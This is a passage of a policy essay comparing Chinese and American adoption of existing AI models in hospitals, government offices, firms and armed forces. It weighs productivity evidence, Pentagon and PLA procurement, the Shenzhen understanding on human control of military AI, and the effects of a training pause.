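Some obstacles had little to do with R1's quality. China Innovation Watch reports that Shanghai's Huashan Hospital had 186 core computer systems on its internal network, and a model can do little with patient records it can't read. In a national survey, 92.3% of hospitals had electronic records, but only 19.7% could connect their data end to end. According to ChinAI, large hospitals also found that a single machine might not serve enough people at once, while small ones had outdated systems that the machine couldn't easily work with.

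Vendors and buyers both had reasons to announce an installation before it worked. Vendors would advertise a deal first and then adapt the machine to the customer, which could take months. Ding thinks that state-owned enterprises and local governments mainly wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to software or to whether a smaller version would have been better value. The companies that sold the most machines already had close relationships with these buyers.

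*DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an analysis in the Chinese state-linked outlet Huanqiu, reports that more than 100 government units had connected to DeepSeek, but that some had copied their neighbours without considering their own needs. It says some also spent heavily on models and computing equipment for uses too limited to justify the expense. It warns that an office that buys without a long-term plan may have to upgrade or rebuild its system within months. A training pause would reduce that risk.

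A better model would have removed other obstacles. R1 works with text, and a seller told Leiphone that many customers need a combination of models that can handle images and specialised tasks. R1 also makes mistakes, which matter more in a hospital than in an advertising agency. Ding cites an earlier Leiphone report that found that general models performed poorly in specific industrial jobs and that the cost of fine-tuning put firms off. A strict pause would leave customers with these problems until somebody found a workaround, though models newer than R1 already solve some of them.

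Beijing has tried to make local governments more selective about adopting AI. In October 2025 China's internet regulator issued guidelines on AI in government, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The regulator encourages officials to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warns them against adopting models indiscriminately and urges lower-level offices to share the systems of those above them. Sharing should save money and put more users on each server, but it could also leave a county office with a system designed for a provincial capital.

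### The American approach

The American government also sees slow adoption as a problem. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published a month before AI Plus, argues that slow adoption by large, established organisations holds the country back more than a lack of models or applications. It blames distrust, complicated regulation and unclear standards. It proposes test sites where companies can try AI tools under lighter rules and share the results. It also proposes programmes in sectors such as health care, energy and agriculture to set standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

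Unlike the State Council, the White House set no target for the share of people or devices using AI. American firms therefore have less reason to exaggerate their AI use to officials, though they may still exaggerate it to investors. The government has more direct influence over its own offices than over firms. The White House plan calls for every federal employee whose work could benefit from advanced language models to have access to them, with training. It also calls for a purchasing system that lets agencies choose among several companies' models.

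In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to first-year prices of $1 per agency for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and 47 cents for Google's Gemini. Such low prices make it easy for agencies to sign up but give them little reason to check whether anyone uses the products.

US federal figures on AI use have a similar weakness to the Chinese ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies listed 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. A listed use can be a pilot or a project still in development, and one may serve far more people than another.

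American firms have an advantage in business software. A company that already rents software for email, accounting and customer records from a supplier such as Microsoft or Salesforce can often get AI as an extra feature. Ding reports that more than 85% of American firms used cloud services in 2018, over twice the Chinese share. He also says that large state-owned Chinese enterprises hesitated to move their data to the cloud because of security concerns, and that rules on where data may be stored made foreign services harder for small firms to use.

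ChinAI adds that Chinese customers are less used to paying for software, partly because piracy was common in the 2000s, which helps explain why sellers offer DeepSeek already installed on a machine. One advantage of a subscription is that the customer has to decide every year whether to renew it, while a hospital that has bought a machine may leave it running for years without asking whether it was worth the money. Software suppliers can also deliver improvements to all their customers at once.

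Tierney and colleagues (2025) report in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* that more than 7,000 doctors at a large Californian medical group used AI to turn conversations with patients into notes in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks. Liu and colleagues found much less use in a cross-section of Chinese hospitals, but a rich organisation with well-connected records should do better. The AI saved the Californian doctors an estimated 16,000 hours, which is only about 22 seconds a visit, so heavy use doesn't guarantee large gains.

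### Bottlenecks that a better model would not remove

The gap between using AI and producing more also appears in software, where AI has spread fastest. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of programmers using AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

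A rough calculation shows what could produce such a result. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which is the 180% increase. The time for a release then falls to

(1 − c) + c / 2.8

of what it was. A 30% rise in releases means that each one takes 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the earlier time, so c is about 0.36. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code.

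| Change | Rise in releases over the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Today's tools | 30% |
| Code written twice as fast again | About 42% |
| Code written instantly | About 56% |
| Today's tools, with all other work taking half the time | About 123% |

If this is right, a firm that reorganised its testing and reviews during a pause could gain much more than a better coding model would have given it. That supports Ding's view that reorganisation matters more than the tool. But counts of coding activity are a poor measure of speed, since a programmer with an AI tool may make more changes that each achieve less. Better models might also take over much of the testing and reviewing, and firms may not be able to halve that work without them. The downloads point to a limit outside the firm, because people have limited use for new software.

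Offices have a different bottleneck. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI tool. In the second half of the six-month experiment, the people who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the number or mix of their tasks.

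One worker can answer email faster without asking anybody, but changing who does what requires managers and colleagues to agree. The experiment gave the tool to individuals, so it couldn't show what would happen if a whole department changed its procedures together. The Chinese ministries hope their expert teams will bring about that kind of change, and the American test sites would let companies try it.

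### Does China's strategy really centre on deployment?

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) claims that China is betting on adoption. That is fair as a description of policy, since China has national targets, ministry plans and local subsidies for adoption, and the United States has nothing as extensive. Brookings also sees Beijing influencing developers' priorities.

The evidence on results is much weaker. Chinese officials can get a model installed in a few weeks, but the rush to install DeepSeek shows that they can install far more than people use. The ministries' 2026 plan for manufacturing still promotes all-in-one machines, months after sellers reported that demand was drying up. The plan may work better in factories, which can measure output more easily than city governments can.

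JPMorganChase also expects each deployment to produce data and feedback that improve Chinese models. Unused machines produce neither, and even busy ones may contribute little. At least 64% of the hospital deployments that Jiang and colleagues found ran privately, and DeepSeek doesn't see what happens on a hospital's own server. Cloud services such as Wenzhou's platform would give Chinese suppliers far more to learn from.

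Physical capacity has a similar problem. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, and attributes this to a shortage of advanced servers. The estimate comes from a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article, so it may be out of date. China Brief, using the same article, notes that the companies behind the building boom included an MSG maker and a textile manufacturer. Many local governments meanwhile found they lacked the computing power to expand their AI services.

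## How armed forces take up existing AI

An army can find out within a few months whether a language model saves time on paperwork, just as a hospital can with its doctors. But an army most wants help with fighting wars, and it may not fight one for decades. Officers therefore judge much of their equipment from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. An American commander may also want a system mainly because the Chinese have one, a motive that hardly affects hospitals.

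### Money and organisation

The best-known account of why some armed forces take up an innovation and others don't comes from Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, calls it adoption-capacity theory. A force needs money to buy or build the new equipment, and it needs an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Each innovation demands a different mix of the two, and the mix determines who adopts it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, describes his cases:

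| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies gave up, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and missiles to sink carriers |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Low | Few states could pay at first, and many relied on American protection |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the older IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

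Adopting existing AI is more like adopting suicide bombing than aircraft carriers, because it takes little money but a lot of organisational change. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free. The hard part is deciding which analysts it replaces, who checks its work and which officers lose authority. Horowitz found that old, successful organisations in which many people can block a change adopt such innovations slowly, and the American armed forces fit that description. But some uses of AI are expensive. A network that links thousands of drones and sensors to a command centre needs secure communications and a great deal of compute, so it is closer to a carrier fleet.

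Existing equipment can also hold back an old force. Horowitz thinks Germany gained on Britain after the dreadnought battleship appeared partly because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are also old and large, so neither China nor the United States has the advantage of starting afresh.

### What electricity did to armies and navies

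In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that a general-purpose technology reaches armed forces as hundreds of separate changes, most of them dull, whereas adoption-capacity theory treats an innovation as one thing that a force either adopts or doesn't. Electricity improved searchlights, gun controls and above all communications, but did not produce the death rays that popular writers of the 1890s expected. Even Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

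These changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because captains disliked taking orders from the shore. Britain's fleet had radio in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany didn't equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI followed the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects might not appear until around the 2050s.

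Ding and Dafoe also disagree with a scenario that Horowitz sketched in 2018, in which military AI stays close to civilian AI, spreads quickly and narrows the gap between the United States and China. Horowitz listed reasons this might not happen, including the cost of compute. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to last because armed forces have to draw engineers, equipment and know-how from civilian industry, and a weak industry can't supply these.

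Ding and Dafoe draw their evidence from comparing Britain and Russia before the First World War. The Russian army sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, so the war cut off its supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans read its unencrypted radio messages and took 100,000 Russian prisoners. But Russian submarines were about as good as foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia's general poverty and military culture can't explain its failure with electricity, since those would have held back its submarines too.

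The comparison is clever, but it rests on a single case, and Russia was much further behind Britain than China is behind the United States. Radio also required a new set in every ship and aeroplane, whereas a soldier with a computer can open a chatbot at once. The disputes over authority are probably similar. Some captains resented receiving orders by radio, and an intelligence officer may resent a commander who prefers the model's summary to the officer's own.

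Ding and Dafoe's argument implies that civilian adoption of AI also affects military power. Electrified factories helped Britain, which had 154 military aircraft in 1914, produce 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War. If existing AI made drone and missile factories more productive, China could gain more than the United States because it has more factories and robots.

### The Pentagon's drive for speed

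On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, had complained that it deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

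The US AI Acceleration Strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including drone swarms, AI agents that help manage a battle, and faster ways to turn intelligence into weapons, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. Each project has a leader who must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, starting in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The AI office must also report monthly on how quickly it deploys AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates." However, a unit could deploy AI quickly without fighting any better.

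GenAI.mil, the project with public results, is a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). On 1 September the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini and offered them to all 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Later that month more than 2 million people used the site in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two thirds of the workforce.

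Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but the June figure probably counts everyone who had ever used the site. Two weeks later, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave a total only slightly higher. If half the staff had been logging in every day, that total would surely have been much larger.

Even so, the growth is very fast. By the method applied earlier to civilian surveys, it implies an adoption rate of about 7 a year, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for American people and firms. A government can give all its staff a tool on the same day and tell them to use it, which no national economy can do. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes staff using AI for the more modest task of drafting reports that Congress requires. Saving time on those reports is useful, but it is little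 evidence that the armed forces would fight better.

### Approval times and permitted uses

New software can't normally run on a military network until a security official grants an "authority to operate", a process that has often taken many months and sometimes more than a year. Under the January strategy, however, the newest models must be available to staff within 30 days, a requirement called AI Model Parity. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that programme managers have to reconcile this requirement with the binding duties in Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026.

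The time it takes to approve models for military use affects the balance with China. Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. If the Pentagon needed a year to clear each model and the PLA needed three months, Chinese officers could be using better AI than American officers, even though American companies made the best models. This is only a possibility, because nobody outside the PLA knows how long its approvals take.

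American suppliers can also refuse certain uses. In his strategy, Hegseth told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using for classified work, insisted on keeping its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant chiefly for foreign threats, and Anthropic sued.

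China's armed forces are less exposed to this kind of dispute. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, a military laboratory can run them on its own servers without DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek can't withdraw them. American forces could use open-weight models in the same way, but the leading American models are closed. In a training pause, the Pentagon would find it harder to replace a supplier after a dispute, since no rival could train a better model.

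### What the PLA buys and writes about

Outsiders learn about the PLA's use of AI mainly from its purchasing notices, patents and journals. In 2021 researchers at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the money went on intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, autonomous vehicles and information warfare. Ding and Dafoe would expect this broad, unglamorous pattern.

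CSET looked again in 2025, at 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State defence groups still won the most, but newer companies and civilian universities had become important suppliers. This suggests that China can bring civilian AI into its armed forces, though Ding is more doubtful. In a working paper, he measures how far defence and civilian industry share research, know-how, facilities and investment, and finds China well behind the United States. He notes that Chinese assessments also report a large gap, while American policymakers increasingly believe China has the advantage.

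DeepSeek's models appeared in PLA tenders soon after the company released R1. Reuters found a dozen such tenders in 2025, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Military hospitals were among the first PLA users, with doctors consulting the model for treatment plans. Other projects were closer to combat. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. These figures come from the system's own developers, and the quick assessments may be poor.

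A tender shows that an office wants something, but not that anyone uses it after delivery. In China's civilian rush to install DeepSeek, many installations saw little use. PLA units probably face a similar temptation to please their superiors with a fashionable purchase.

Chinese military writers are often franker about the obstacles than foreign commentators. A 2024 CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles found defence experts worried about collecting and managing data, about sensors and communications, and about whether commanders could trust the results. ChatBIT, a military chatbot described in 2024, illustrates the data problem. Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it by adapting a small version of Llama, an American open-weight model, with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Hardware is another obstacle. Reuters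 found PLA-linked researchers still citing Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from sale to China, a dependence similar to Russia's on foreign transformers.

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and border fighting continued into the 1980s. Its newspapers have complained for years of the "five incapables", meaning some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The United States has far more recent experience, and the Pentagon counts data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among its strengths, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. But those operations were mostly against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the data may be a poor guide to a naval war over Taiwan.

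Inexperience may make AI more attractive to the PLA. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. Officers who struggle to assess a situation would welcome AI that does it for them, but they would also be the least able to notice its errors.

### What is secret

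Most of the evidence needed to settle the comparison is classified. The Pentagon publishes its strategy and the number of people who use GenAI.mil, but not how often its models make mistakes on secret networks or how much they contribute to choosing targets. The PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive tenders, so the purchasing studies leave out an unknown share of its spending, probably including spending on the systems closest to combat.

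Both governments also have reasons to mislead. They may hide a capability they intend to use or, to deter the other, boast about one that doesn't work. Public evidence shows that both forces are buying AI for many purposes and that American staff use chatbots heavily for office work, but it can't show which force would gain more from AI in a war.

### Why fast adoption may not add strength

In "Machine Failing" (2024), an article on military accidents, Ding blames many software failures on the way armed forces buy software. They hand development to contractors and give the people who will operate the software little say, so design mistakes surface years later, when it is in use.

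He tests the idea on four cases. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew wrongly believed that the climbing aircraft was descending towards them, and the ship's displays made the change in altitude hard to see. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet. In 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering, partly because of a confusing touch-screen system, and the ship hit a tanker, killing ten of them. During the 2021 airlift from Kabul, by contrast, software engineers updated planning tools while the flights continued.

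In all four cases, much depended on the software around the machine and on whether its users could get it changed. A training pause would leave armed forces free to do that work and give them more time for it, while a 30-day target for installing each new model would give them less. The January strategy openly accepts having less time in exchange for speed, and ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfectly aligned AI.

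Mistakes in a report to Congress do little harm and staff can learn from them, but mistakes by an agent that helps manage a battle may come to light only when people die. A bad accident could also turn commanders against AI for years. The force that adopts fastest could therefore end up weaker, or at least slower, than one that tested for longer. Ding's cases involve older and simpler software, and four cases can't show how often such failures happen. But the three accidents occurred in what was already the most experienced armed force in the world, which is a bad sign for less experienced ones.

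### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who described the agreement on CNBC the next day. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, quotes him giving two versions of it in one sentence: people should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, and it should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

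A rule about any decision would be much broader than a rule about major actions. Many warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. The first rule would seem to forbid that, while the second probably wouldn't. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained what counted as a major action, how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

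According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't mention military use. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than that agreement but a much weaker commitment.

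The understanding would limit adoption very little even if both sides kept to it. Logistics, maintenance, translation, intelligence analysis and paperwork fall outside it, and so does an AI that recommends a target for an officer to approve. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already called for human judgement over the use of force. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and a Reuters report in The Straits Times gave his view that the rivalry over AI would not affect it. Hegseth announced plans seven weeks before the summit for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Frudd reports no sign that he has changed them.

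Requiring human approval could still slow the uses where speed matters most. Suppose a staff needs 50 minutes to analyse a threat and a commander needs ten to decide. AI that made the analysis ten times as fast would cut the total from 60 minutes to 15, and no further improvement in the analysis could bring it below ten. Commanders would then be under pressure to decide faster, until their approval became a formality. The doctors in Qingdao who accepted nearly all of a diagnostic system's suggestions may already have reached that point, even without the pressure of combat. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders in war may also come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

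In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human responsibility and soldiers' own skills, but neither has passed.

### If a pause left military use free

Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A training pause that bound both countries would meet that objection, but it would also close off the easiest way to stay ahead. Officers who couldn't count on a better model next year would have to get more out of this year's. They might respond as navies did after the 1922 limit on battleships, when they turned to building cruisers. Each side would also see less of what the other was doing, since companies publish benchmark scores for new models but armies don't publish how well they use old ones. That uncertainty could push both to field systems early.

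Slow approval would matter less during a pause. While models keep improving, a force that takes a year to clear each one is always a year behind. If training stopped, it would catch up with the best available model within a year. That should reduce the pressure for rules like the Pentagon's 30-day target for installing new models, because there would soon be no new models to install. The Pentagon might then use the time for testing, or it might clear existing models for riskier jobs.

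A pause would also remove one reason for haste, the fear that the rival is about to train an overwhelmingly powerful model. Many generals want AI quickly because of that fear. Others want it because drones and jamming have changed the war in Ukraine, and a pause would not reassure them.

A pause would probably increase the pressure to field existing systems, at least in drones, cyber operations and battle management, where each side's gain is the other's loss. The pressure would be weaker in logistics and administration. There is no direct evidence for either claim. The Pentagon still opened ChatGPT to its staff on 1 September after OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August, but the Pentagon had presumably planned the rollout before the halt.

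Ding and Dafoe's timetable suggests that an army could give every soldier a chatbot within two years but could not rebuild itself around AI in that time. A force hurrying to show results would probably fit AI into its existing procedures, much as factory owners first used electric motors to turn their old drive shafts. The most dangerous shortcut would be to let existing models act on their own in combat, which would be tempting because it requires little reorganisation and seems to offer an immediate advantage.

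Negotiators could try to close that route by turning the Shenzhen understanding into a list of actions that always need a person's approval. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for missile silos. Satellites can photograph a silo, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the requirement.
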